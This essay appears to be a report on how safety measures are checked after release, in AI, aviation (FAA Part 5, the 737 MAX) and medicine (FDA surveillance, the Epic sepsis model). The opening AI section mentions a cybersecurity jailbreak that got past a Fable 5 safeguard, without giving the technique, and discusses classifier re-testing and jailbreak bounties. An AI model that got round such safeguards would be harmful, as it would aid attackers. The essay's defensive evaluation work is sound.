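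Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. About 300 trials without a failure would be enough to support this claim, which covers only that technique. The company also says that much weaker models could find the same software flaws. If so, the safeguard's failure gave attackers almost no extra help, and a developer following Clymer and colleagues would have had little reason to withdraw the model. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

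In this case, a developer and a government re-tested a safeguard within weeks, but only after an outsider, Amazon, had found a fault. Amazon is not a typical outsider, because it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. Anthropic has since opened a bounty for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 and said it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It also promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing, and to provide staff and computing power. Government testing moves part of the cost to public budgets, but the arrangement is for models and risks that matter to national security, which excludes most product teams.

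Automated tests can do the routine work more cheaply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack that testers discover into an automatic test that each new version must pass. At the illustrative price, testing monthly updates against 1,000 known attacks would cost $600 a year if each test is a chat, or $240,000 if each is an agent task.

There is little public evidence that developers re-test safeguards against misuse after release. OpenAI's separate safety scores for its May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant are a clear example of repeated offline testing, but they cover disallowed content in general. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cites offline tests and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence that the new model resists attacks better than its predecessor. In its safety framework, xAI promises to "continually evaluate and improve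 robustness", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the framework only 10% for proof that its safeguards are sufficient, partly because xAI explained so little about how it would do this.

Rerunning a set of known attacks will catch an old weakness that an update has reopened, but not a new technique. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites a study of tests on 100 generative AI products, which found that automation widened coverage but human oversight was still essential. Automation can therefore eliminate most of the 12,000 hours of routine review in the example, but it saves much less of the $1 million spent on skilled testers.

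## Aviation: checking safety controls in service

US airlines are legally required to check their safety controls, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to test a safety measure after release. Under Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 5), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airlines to run a safety management system (SMS), a set of processes for finding hazards, controlling them and checking the controls. The checking part is called safety assurance.

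### The cycle in Part 5

eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* requires an airline to start by analysing a system, including its purpose, surroundings, procedures, staff and equipment. The airline uses this analysis to identify hazards, which are anything that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident or incident. It then assesses the risk of each hazard, based on how severe and how likely the effects would be. If the risk is unacceptable, the airline designs a risk control. Before introducing the control, it must judge whether the remaining risk would be acceptable (section 5.55).

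That step roughly corresponds to an AI developer's testing before launch, but an airline's duties continue once the control is in use. It must collect data through monitoring, audits, investigations and staff reports (section 5.71), and use them to evaluate whether its controls are effective (section 5.73). If a control is ineffective, the airline must reopen the risk analysis, and it must have a process for correcting the deficiency (section 5.75). It must also repeat the analysis whenever it revises an existing system.

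Part 5 leaves the airline to decide how often to run evaluations, which tests to use and how much risk is acceptable. As in AI, there are no agreed thresholds of the kind that practitioners at the NIST workshops wanted, but an airline must set measurable safety objectives and assess its performance against them.

### One control from start to finish

Suppose an airline makes 10,000 landings a month. Its flight data show that 400 times a month, an aircraft is too fast or above the correct descent path when it is 1,000 feet above the runway, and that the crew lands anyway 380 of those times. The hazard is that an aircraft might run off the end of the runway.

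The airline introduces a rule that any crew outside the limits at 1,000 feet must abandon the landing and try again. First it checks that the rule would not create a worse problem, since every abandoned landing puts an aircraft back into busy airspace. It trains its pilots and sets a target of 90% compliance.

Over the next three months, 1,200 aircraft are outside the limits. Crews abandon 480 of these landings (40%) and complete the other 720. Pilots file only 25 reports about the completed landings, so an airline that relied on reports would think the rule was working. The recorders show that it falls far short of the target, so the airline has to reopen its analysis.

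The airline finds that 450 of the 720 landings were at one airport, where air traffic controllers keep aircraft high until late in the approach. Part 5 requires the airline to report a hazard to others who could help reduce it, so it contacts the controllers, who agree to let aircraft descend earlier. Over the next three months, 750 aircraft are outside the limits, and crews land 150 of them. Compliance is now 80%, still below the target, but risky landings have fallen by nearly four-fifths.

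These numbers are invented, but they illustrate an advantage that airlines have over chatbot developers. Runway accidents are too rare for one airline to judge a control by counting them, so it needs a substitute measure, as a developer does for self-harm. The flight recorder measures speed and height on every approach, including those that pilots don't report, but a chatbot developer has no such record of the cases its safety measures miss.

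### Manufacturers and the international standard

The FAA issued Part 5 for airlines in 2015. In April 2024 it extended the rule to charter and air-tour operators, and to manufacturers that hold both the design and production approvals for the same product. Existing manufacturers had to submit a plan by November 2024 and have until 28 May 2027 to put the system into practice. The FAA told the Senate that Boeing had been setting one up before the law required it.

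The matching international standard is Annex 19, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. ICAO divides an SMS into four components, with twelve elements in total. The safety assurance component has three elements: measuring safety performance, managing change and continuously improving the system.

ICAO applies all twelve elements to organisations of every size. If one pilot does all the work of a business, the FAA exempts it from several duties, such as running a confidential reporting system for employees. A small company therefore still has to check its controls but does not need an airline's bureaucracy.

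### Resources, skills and information

Some of the AI practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had to campaign within their companies for time and money to evaluate their products. In aviation, Part 5 addresses such shortages by requiring each organisation it covers, including airlines, to name a single accountable executive. This person has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety performance. The executive must regularly review that performance and order action when it is poor.

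The executive must also appoint "sufficient" managers to monitor whether controls are effective. Part 5 does not define "sufficient", so an executive could still underfund safety, but would find it harder to blame someone else for the shortage. The organisation must specify which levels of management may accept a risk. Many AI product teams seem never to have decided this.

Organisations must train everyone with duties under the SMS. Inspectors need training too, because they have to judge systems that differ from one company to another. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), whose members include the American and European regulators, wrote a guide for them, the *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019). It recommends skills in auditing, interviewing, risk management and human factors, as well as practice during a live evaluation. Inspectors also have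 to understand the difference between compliance and performance.

The guide has four ratings for each process in an SMS. In the landing example, the process for checking the rule is "present" if the airline has documented it and "suitable" if it fits the airline's size and risks. It is "operating" if staff use it and it produces results. It is "effective" only if it achieves what the airline wants, such as fewer landings from bad approaches. An AI developer's published policy would usually be evidence only that a process is "present".

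Inspectors should issue a finding, which is a formal criticism, if a process is not operating. If it operates but is not effective, they should not issue a finding, though they may suggest improvements. This leniency has some justification, because a company that expects punishment when a control fails has a reason to hide the failure. However, it also means that regulators apply the least pressure on the most important question, which is whether the process is effective.

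SM ICG's *Safety Oversight Following the Implementation of Safety Management Systems* (2022) acknowledges that little practical guidance existed on overseeing an SMS already in use. It explains that regulators knew how to check compliance but were still developing ways to tell whether a working system was effective.

Aviation also has better sources of information. Airlines can use incident reports and flight data monitoring, which analyses recordings from ordinary flights. Part 5 adds a confidential system for employees to report problems without fear of reprisal. Manufacturers that hold both approvals must send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months.

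Recordings and reports are useful for different things. The European Safety, Reliability and Data Association's guidelines, *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), describe automatic systems that record trains passing red signals. These systems are likely to produce more reports than drivers do, but with less context and some false alarms. In the landing example, the recorder shows that the crew landed too fast, while the pilots can explain that the controller had kept them high.

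### How practice falls short

A legal duty to collect data does not guarantee that the data are reliable. In *Factors affecting the collection of safety data*, a doctoral thesis at Coventry University, Ioannou (2018) studied what kept aviation companies in the Mediterranean from collecting reliable data for their safety indicators, the measures they use to judge their own performance. She interviewed safety managers and officers at five organisations, then surveyed aviation employees.

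The obstacles resemble those in AI. They include lack of training, fear of punishment, impractical reporting systems, and how managers allocate money, staff and time. Some managers took no interest in safety or delayed investigations. Ioannou concludes that safety management systems work differently in practice from how they are meant to, and that such factors may lower the quality of the data. Poor data could then mislead a company about its safety.

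The thesis is good evidence that a lack of resources can weaken safety assurance even where the law requires it. It does not show how often this happens, because the survey measured employees' perceptions and the interviews covered only five organisations. Ioannou also suggests that national culture may make a safety management system harder to adopt in small Mediterranean countries, so her results may not apply to a large American airline.

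ESReDA's guidelines cover hazardous industries more broadly, including energy and transport. They divide learning from an accident into five steps: reporting it, analysing it, planning corrective actions, carrying them out, and monitoring whether they work. Lack of time can hinder the first two steps, and poor training can make the analysis superficial. Lack of time or budget can also stop a company from carrying out the corrections.

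ESReDA gives different reasons for problems with the last step. A poor result may look like criticism of the manager who approved the action. Staff may carry out a required check without thinking about its purpose, or safety professionals may be too confident in their earlier decisions. Other changes to the system can make it hard to isolate the effect of one action, a problem that AI developers also have when they update a model. The organisation may also have no systematic way to review effectiveness.

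Time, money and skill are not on that list, which suggests that they are not the main reasons why hazardous industries fail to evaluate their safety measures. However, the guidelines are the judgement of a group of specialists who did not count how often each reason applied. Scarce resources may also prevent evaluation indirectly, because an organisation that lacks the resources to make a correction has nothing to evaluate. ESReDA adds that cost pressure can gradually push organisations towards the limits of acceptable performance without anyone deciding to disregard safety.

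The guidelines cite a study of Swedish railways by Cedergren, who found that almost one in five recommendations from accident investigators led to no corrective action. The people he interviewed mainly said that the recommendations were too vague or outside their organisation's powers, which are problems that more money would not have solved.

Companies could try to change their safety culture, the shared values and behaviour that put safety ahead of competing goals. In *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*, Beckel, Yetter and Worthington (2026) reviewed research for the FAA on how to do this. They write that many attempts fail because they lack evidence-based strategies. They found no interventions for a questioning attitude or systematic decision-making, two of the ten traits in their model of a good safety culture.

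The most encouraging result came from a railway programme that combined feedback between colleagues, analysis of safety problems and training for leaders. Risky behaviour fell by 80%, and derailments and incidents by 81%. It is hard to tell which part of the programme helped most, or how much would have changed without it. Beckel and colleagues looked only for peer-reviewed articles, and successful programmes are probably more likely to lead to publications. Still, the programme is an example of people judging a safety measure by its results in service.

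### The 737 MAX before its first crash

The gap in research on decision-making matters because an organisation can evaluate a control, get a worrying result and still not act in time. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. Its new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when it was not too high.

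Boeing changed MCAS during flight testing but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts failed. In December 2018 it told the FAA that this had not broken any rule, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*. A software developer that updates a model and relies on the old test results takes a similar risk.

Another feature, an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on most of the aircraft already in service. It worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional indicator. Several Boeing employees knew this, but the company did not tell the airlines or the FAA, and pilots did not know about the fault. Boeing went on delivering aircraft with it. Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety, and the House committee accepts that the fault may not have directly endangered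 any aircraft.

### The interim measure and the risk estimate

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, reminding pilots how to respond if the system that trims the aircraft's nose up or down ran out of control. FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* notes that the directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA had already decided that the permanent fix was to redesign the software, so the directive was an interim control that depended on pilots reacting correctly.

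The FAA then estimated the remaining risk using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes as a process for calculating risks in aircraft already in service. The FAA prepared the estimate on 3 December, and a review board in Seattle considered it on 11 December.

The FAA's analysis indicated that without a redesign of MCAS, the Max fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its lifetime, even with the directive in force. The FAA had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), crews were supposed to do this within 10 seconds.

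The House committee calculates one crash every two years for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a 30-year life. Good Morning America gives the life as about 45 years, which would mean one crash every three years. Both rates are averages for a fleet many times larger than the 387 aircraft flying by March 2019, so the estimate implied a much lower risk in the short term.

A rough calculation shows how much lower. If every aircraft carries the same risk each year, the probability of at least one crash among *N* aircraft in *t* years is:

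$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{15Nt}{4{,}800 \times 30}\right)$$

With 387 aircraft, the chance of a crash between 3 December and 10 March was about 1%. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and the chance of a crash by the end of that month was about 3%. Both figures would roughly double if the fleet grew slowly enough to average only 2,400 aircraft over the 30 years. These estimates are reconstructed from the published totals, and the FAA may have reasoned differently, but they help explain how officials could have thought the redesign could wait.

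The answer depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If the risk rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail to respond correctly, the same formula gives these results:

| Crews who fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash by 10 March | Chance by the end of July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 1% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 10% | 23% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 41% | 73% |

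Boeing already had reason to doubt the first row. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA or its customers. The slow response was a strong reason to measure the failure rate, although a single case could not establish it.

A simulator trial with ordinary airline crews could have tested the FAA's assumption. If one crew in ten fails, a trial with 30 crews has about a 96% chance of showing at least one failure. Showing that fewer than one in 100 fail would take about 300 crews without a failure, but the FAA did not need that much precision to learn that its assumption was badly wrong.

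### The decision to keep flying

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of them in the five months after the first crash. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, and MCAS again played a part. The two crashes killed 346 people, as FlightGlobal reported.

Committee staff later asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, whether the agency had decided that the changes could wait. "Yes, we did," he replied. He argued that pilots are part of the system and that designers rely on them to do certain things. This principle is reasonable in general, since pilots deal with many kinds of failure, but the FAA had no good measurement of how well they would deal with this one.

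Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the first accident. In later written answers, he said the agency had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS's role. The FAA did not tell the committee which senior officials had known about the risk estimate. Bahrami said he was unfamiliar with the estimate's details.

The House report is highly critical. The majority party's staff prepared it, according to the committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT) was less critical in a 2023 report. According to HSToday, he found that the FAA's response had broadly followed its own procedures, which deliberately leave room for engineers' judgement.

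According to that finding, the FAA followed its procedures, but the procedures themselves may have been flawed. The agency had not updated its guidance on such risk assessments for more than ten years, it lacked measurements of how pilots react to unusual situations, and its engineers did not all receive the same training. The inspector general also recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet.

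This last recommendation addresses the most important failure, which was that the estimate did not oblige anyone to ground the aircraft, restrict its use or stop deliveries. The estimate exceeded the FAA's guideline for acceptable risk, by more than two times according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, although the rates printed in that article do not match that ratio. An evaluation like this protects passengers only if someone has to act on it. The FAA might still have chosen to keep the fleet flying, but a documented procedure would have required a named official to justify that choice.

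Shepardson reports for Reuters that on 12 March, after the second crash, an FAA engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the guideline. The FAA grounded the aircraft the next day. According to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, the agency had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled an internal recommendation. Waiting for better data can prevent a serious mistake, but here passengers bore the risk in the meantime.

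### How far resources explain the failure

The FAA lacked skills and staff, but that does not explain why its risk estimate had so little effect. The inspector general found in 2021 that the agency had too little expertise and too few staff to oversee the Boeing employees who approved parts of the aircraft on its behalf, according to airfreight.news' *Watchdog Calls FAA Oversight Still Inadequate After Reforms*. Better training might also have led to a more realistic estimate. But the agency had completed the estimate within five weeks of the first crash, and the result was alarming even under an optimistic assumption.

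At Boeing, incentives were more of a problem than scarcity. The company had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the previous model. This gave Boeing a strong financial reason to avoid simulator training and to assume pilots would cope with MCAS without it. In January 2020, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

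Boeing's interests may also have affected the tests that followed. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that the company had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA was then deciding whether the aircraft could return to service, and the tests measured reaction times that it had previously assumed.

The FAA lifted the grounding of the 737 MAX on 18 November 2020 with a directive that required corrections to the aircraft and new minimum standards for pilot training (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2022). During this second approval, the agency checked the design changes itself instead of delegating the work to Boeing.

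Part 5 did not apply to aircraft manufacturers in 2018, and it governs companies, not the FAA's own decisions, so the case does not directly test it. Part 5 would now require a manufacturer to repeat its analysis after changing a system like MCAS, and to reopen the analysis if a control proved ineffective. It does not require the company to stop deliveries, or airlines to stop flying, until the analysis is finished. The regulator or the executives concerned still decide that.

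The FAA's later record suggests that it has found such follow-up difficult. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the National Academies made 13 recommendations for improving the risk method, and that the FAA had declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the Academies' panel. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024) found those processes ineffective. It made 16 recommendations, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*, and was published nine months after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight.

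Pilots had to manage another hazard on the MAX while they waited for a permanent fix. According to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, the inspector general warned that an engine part was linked to smoke in the cockpit and that training simulators did not adequately reproduce the smoke. He urged the FAA to tell pilots about the risk, make sure airlines trained them for it, and monitor how long the permanent fix would take to reach every aircraft.

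## Medicine: surveillance after approval and methods borrowed from aviation

Drug and device companies, like airlines, have duties that continue once their products are in service. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug is safe and effective enough to sell, based mostly on clinical trials. Trials leave a lot unknown, so companies, doctors and the FDA keep gathering evidence while patients use the product. This is called post-market surveillance.

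### Why trials are not enough

Drug trials usually include far fewer people than may later take the drug. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 patients. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. If it includes none, the calculation used earlier for safeguards (three divided by the number of trials, or here the number of patients) rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have liver failure.

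Trials can also fail to detect that a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. If 1% of untreated patients have a heart attack in a year and the drug raises this to 1.5%, a one-year trial with 1,500 people in each group would have, on average, 15 heart attacks in the untreated group and 22 or 23 in the treated group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Trials also often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, who may react differently to the drug. A six-month trial cannot show a harm that takes five years to develop.

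Many medical devices reach the market with less evidence than drugs do. Under the FDA's most common route (510(k)), a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a clinical trial. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that of more than 1,300 AI devices the FDA had authorised, only three had been tested to see whether they improved patients' health. More than three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, where companies usually test whether software reads a scan correctly. That is a reasonable test of the software, but it does not show whether patients do better.

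### What reports, required studies and recalls can detect

Doctors and patients can voluntarily report suspected harm to the FDA, and manufacturers must pass on many of the reports they receive. These reports are best at revealing harm that is rare, striking and occurs soon after treatment. If doctors reported one in ten of the 100 liver failures in the example, the FDA would have ten reports of something that seldom happens to otherwise healthy people, which might be enough to start an investigation. The reports could not show how common the harm was, because nobody would know how many cases had gone unreported. Extra heart attacks might produce no reports, since a doctor would have little reason to blame the drug.

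Reporting is weaker for devices. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics consider device surveillance too lenient compared with drug surveillance. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a review of such reports, describes device reporting as often sporadic and predicts especially low rates for indirect harm from AI. This prediction is plausible because if software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, neither the radiologist nor the patient knows there is anything to report.

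The FDA's database of device reports, MAUDE, also lacks much of the information an investigator would want. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines the database's reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and finds that many entries were missing and others were inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports did not cover the most significant risks, such as the risk that a model's training data did not resemble the patients it later assessed.

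Companies recall a product after someone has found a fault in it. They may withdraw the product or repair it where it is, for instance with a software update. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reports of harm or malfunction after release, and that companies had recalled 5.8%. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. This may be because AI devices are safer or because their faults are harder to notice.

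The FDA can also require a company to run a specific study after approval. Of the three methods, this is the closest to a post-deployment evaluation, because it starts with a question and a plan for answering it. A study that compares 100,000 people who take a drug with 100,000 similar people who do not could detect the rise in heart attacks that the trial missed. Researchers would expect about 1,500 heart attacks among the people taking the drug and 1,000 among the others.

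A required study is useful only once the company finishes it. The FDA tracks each study against its original timetable and publishes its status. Patients can take a drug for years while its study is on schedule but has not yet produced an answer, so the share of studies on schedule is a poor guide to how many have produced answers.

Late studies are most worrying after an accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if it agrees to confirm the benefit later. Once the drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry, because a bad result could take the drug off the market. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants such an approval. This gives the company a reason to start the trial while it still needs the FDA's approval.

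### Where the 9% figure comes from

Williams and Scurrell, who repeated the unusable survey figure for small firms, also state that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They cite *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which attributes the figure to "a recent review". That review is almost certainly *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024).

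Muralidharan and colleagues read the public approval summaries of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Of these summaries, 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning one that would follow the device in future use. The researchers did not ask companies whether they had a surveillance plan or were monitoring their devices.

The difference matters because the summaries often leave out basic information. Only 70.4% contained a study of the device's performance before approval, and 62.8% gave no sample size. A company that did not publish the size of its main study may well have left out its surveillance plan too, or made the plan after the FDA published the summary. The true share of devices with a plan could therefore be well above 9%. On the other hand, a company may never have finished the study it promised in its summary, and a study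 of a device's performance would not necessarily test its safety measures.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that encourages companies applying to sell an AI device to explain how they will monitor its performance in use. That September it asked the public how best to measure this performance. Such guidance is not binding, and neither step requires the makers of devices already on sale to test them.

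Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring lacks statistical methods that need few confirmed diagnoses and whose rates of false alarms and missed declines are specified in advance. Confirming diagnoses is labor-intensive because a clinician may have to review each patient's records. Methods that require less of this work would be more useful to a hospital that wants to test a device but cannot spare the clinicians than to one that has never considered testing it.

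### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise it as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff if the score was high. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

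In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model at their own hospital, Michigan Medicine, which was already using it. They took the records of 27,697 patients over ten months in 2018 and 2019, covering 38,455 hospitalisations. Instead of Epic's definition of sepsis, they used criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By these criteria, 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis. NHLBI, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, reports that the model missed 1,709 of them and sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. The rest of this table follows from those figures:

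| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,100 |
| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,800 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was therefore 843 out of 2,552, or 33%. Only about 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis. The absence of an alert gave doctors almost no reason to relax, because about 5.4% of hospitalisations without one involved sepsis, compared with 6.6% overall.

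The researchers also measured discrimination, which is how well the scores separate patients who develop sepsis from those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC):

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{sepsis}} > S_{\text{no sepsis}})$$

The two scores, *S*, belong to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and a randomly chosen patient without it, and ties count as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

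Most of the difference comes from how each side defined sepsis and dated its onset. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted, because an alert at that point is too late to help much. Singh criticised Epic's definition as imprecise and not clinically meaningful, but did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis.

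University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before a patient's first tests or treatment. Much of its apparent accuracy may have come from tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they were already worried.

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had set the alert threshold too low, which produced more false alarms. The threshold objection is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and the AUROC would have stayed the same because it covers every possible threshold. The tuning objection is stronger because a model adjusted to local patients might do better, though a hospital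 would still have to test the tuned version to find out.

Epic's spokesperson also told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is about 7% of the 2,552 cases. The Michigan study did not measure how much harm each missed case does or how much time staff lose to each alert, so it does not show whether finding those patients would justify some 6,100 false alarms.

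Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients or visits and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Most of these data probably came from the nine hospitals in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, where the model's performance varied by hospital.

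The best evidence in the model's favour comes from a randomised trial in an emergency department at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, reports that the alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes for patients, without increasing harmful treatment. Because the trial was randomised, it is stronger evidence of benefit than an AUROC would be. A model that discriminates poorly can still help patients if someone checks each alert quickly. In this trial, pharmacists as well as doctors saw the alerts, so it does not show that the alerts helped in hospitals that simply switched them on.

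### Why hospitals had not found the problem

Hospitals had used the model for about three years before the Michigan study appeared. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, the researchers wrote that little information about the model's performance was public and that nobody had yet published an independent validation. They attributed its spread partly to how easily hospitals could add it to their existing records software, and to loose federal regulation.

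Pew Charitable Trusts also notes that hospitals had no central body to which they had to report patients who received poor care because of faulty AI. The FDA did not clear its first AI tool for detecting sepsis until 2024, and that tool came from a company other than Epic. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Transparency an Epic Deception* says that Epic paid hospitals for adopting its model. These payments may have discouraged questions about it.

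The misses were also hard to see on the ward. When the model failed to alert, the patient looked like any other whose sepsis doctors had recognised late. Staff did see the alerts, and some were for patients they were already treating, which could have made the model seem accurate. To find the 1,709 misses, someone had to choose a definition of sepsis that did not depend on the alerts and apply it to every patient, including the tens of thousands for whom the model had not issued an alert.

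Michigan tested the model using records it already held, so a lack of data does not explain why other hospitals had not done the same. A shortage of skilled staff is a likelier explanation for small hospitals, which may employ nobody who could design such a study. The large academic hospitals that used the model did have such people, but these hospitals seem to have had no duty to test it and, given Epic's published figures, no obvious reason to doubt it.

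### What followed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version used the international consensus definition of sepsis, which an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review had not existed when the company built the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Hospitals could now train the model further on their own patients' records.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four health systems that had just put it into use. They covered 227,091 hospital encounters and calculated the old version's scores in the background for comparison. The new version did better everywhere, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of cases in each:

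| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

All four had first trained the model on their own records, but the results varied widely. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. A test in one hospital is therefore a poor substitute for a test in another, even when both use the same product.

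The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic's model cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model gave useful warning in about 42% of cases there.

Testing a model already in use also made its accuracy harder to measure. The study identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt them to do. The alerts could therefore make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing doctors the alerts, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.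 They did not study whether the new version saved lives.

Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025. Four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original. The study's poor result did not oblige any of them to replace it. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them locally.

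### The hierarchy of risk controls

A sepsis alert protects a patient only if someone reads it and acts. Safety specialists in other industries tend to distrust measures that depend on people to act, and many rank the alternatives using a hierarchy of risk controls. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) lists five levels in order of preference: removing the hazard, substituting something safer, engineering controls such as a guard on a machine, administrative controls such as training and procedures, and protective equipment.

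The ranking makes sense in a factory, where a guard over a blade protects even workers who don't pay attention to a warning sign. Many health systems have adopted the hierarchy, along with other methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

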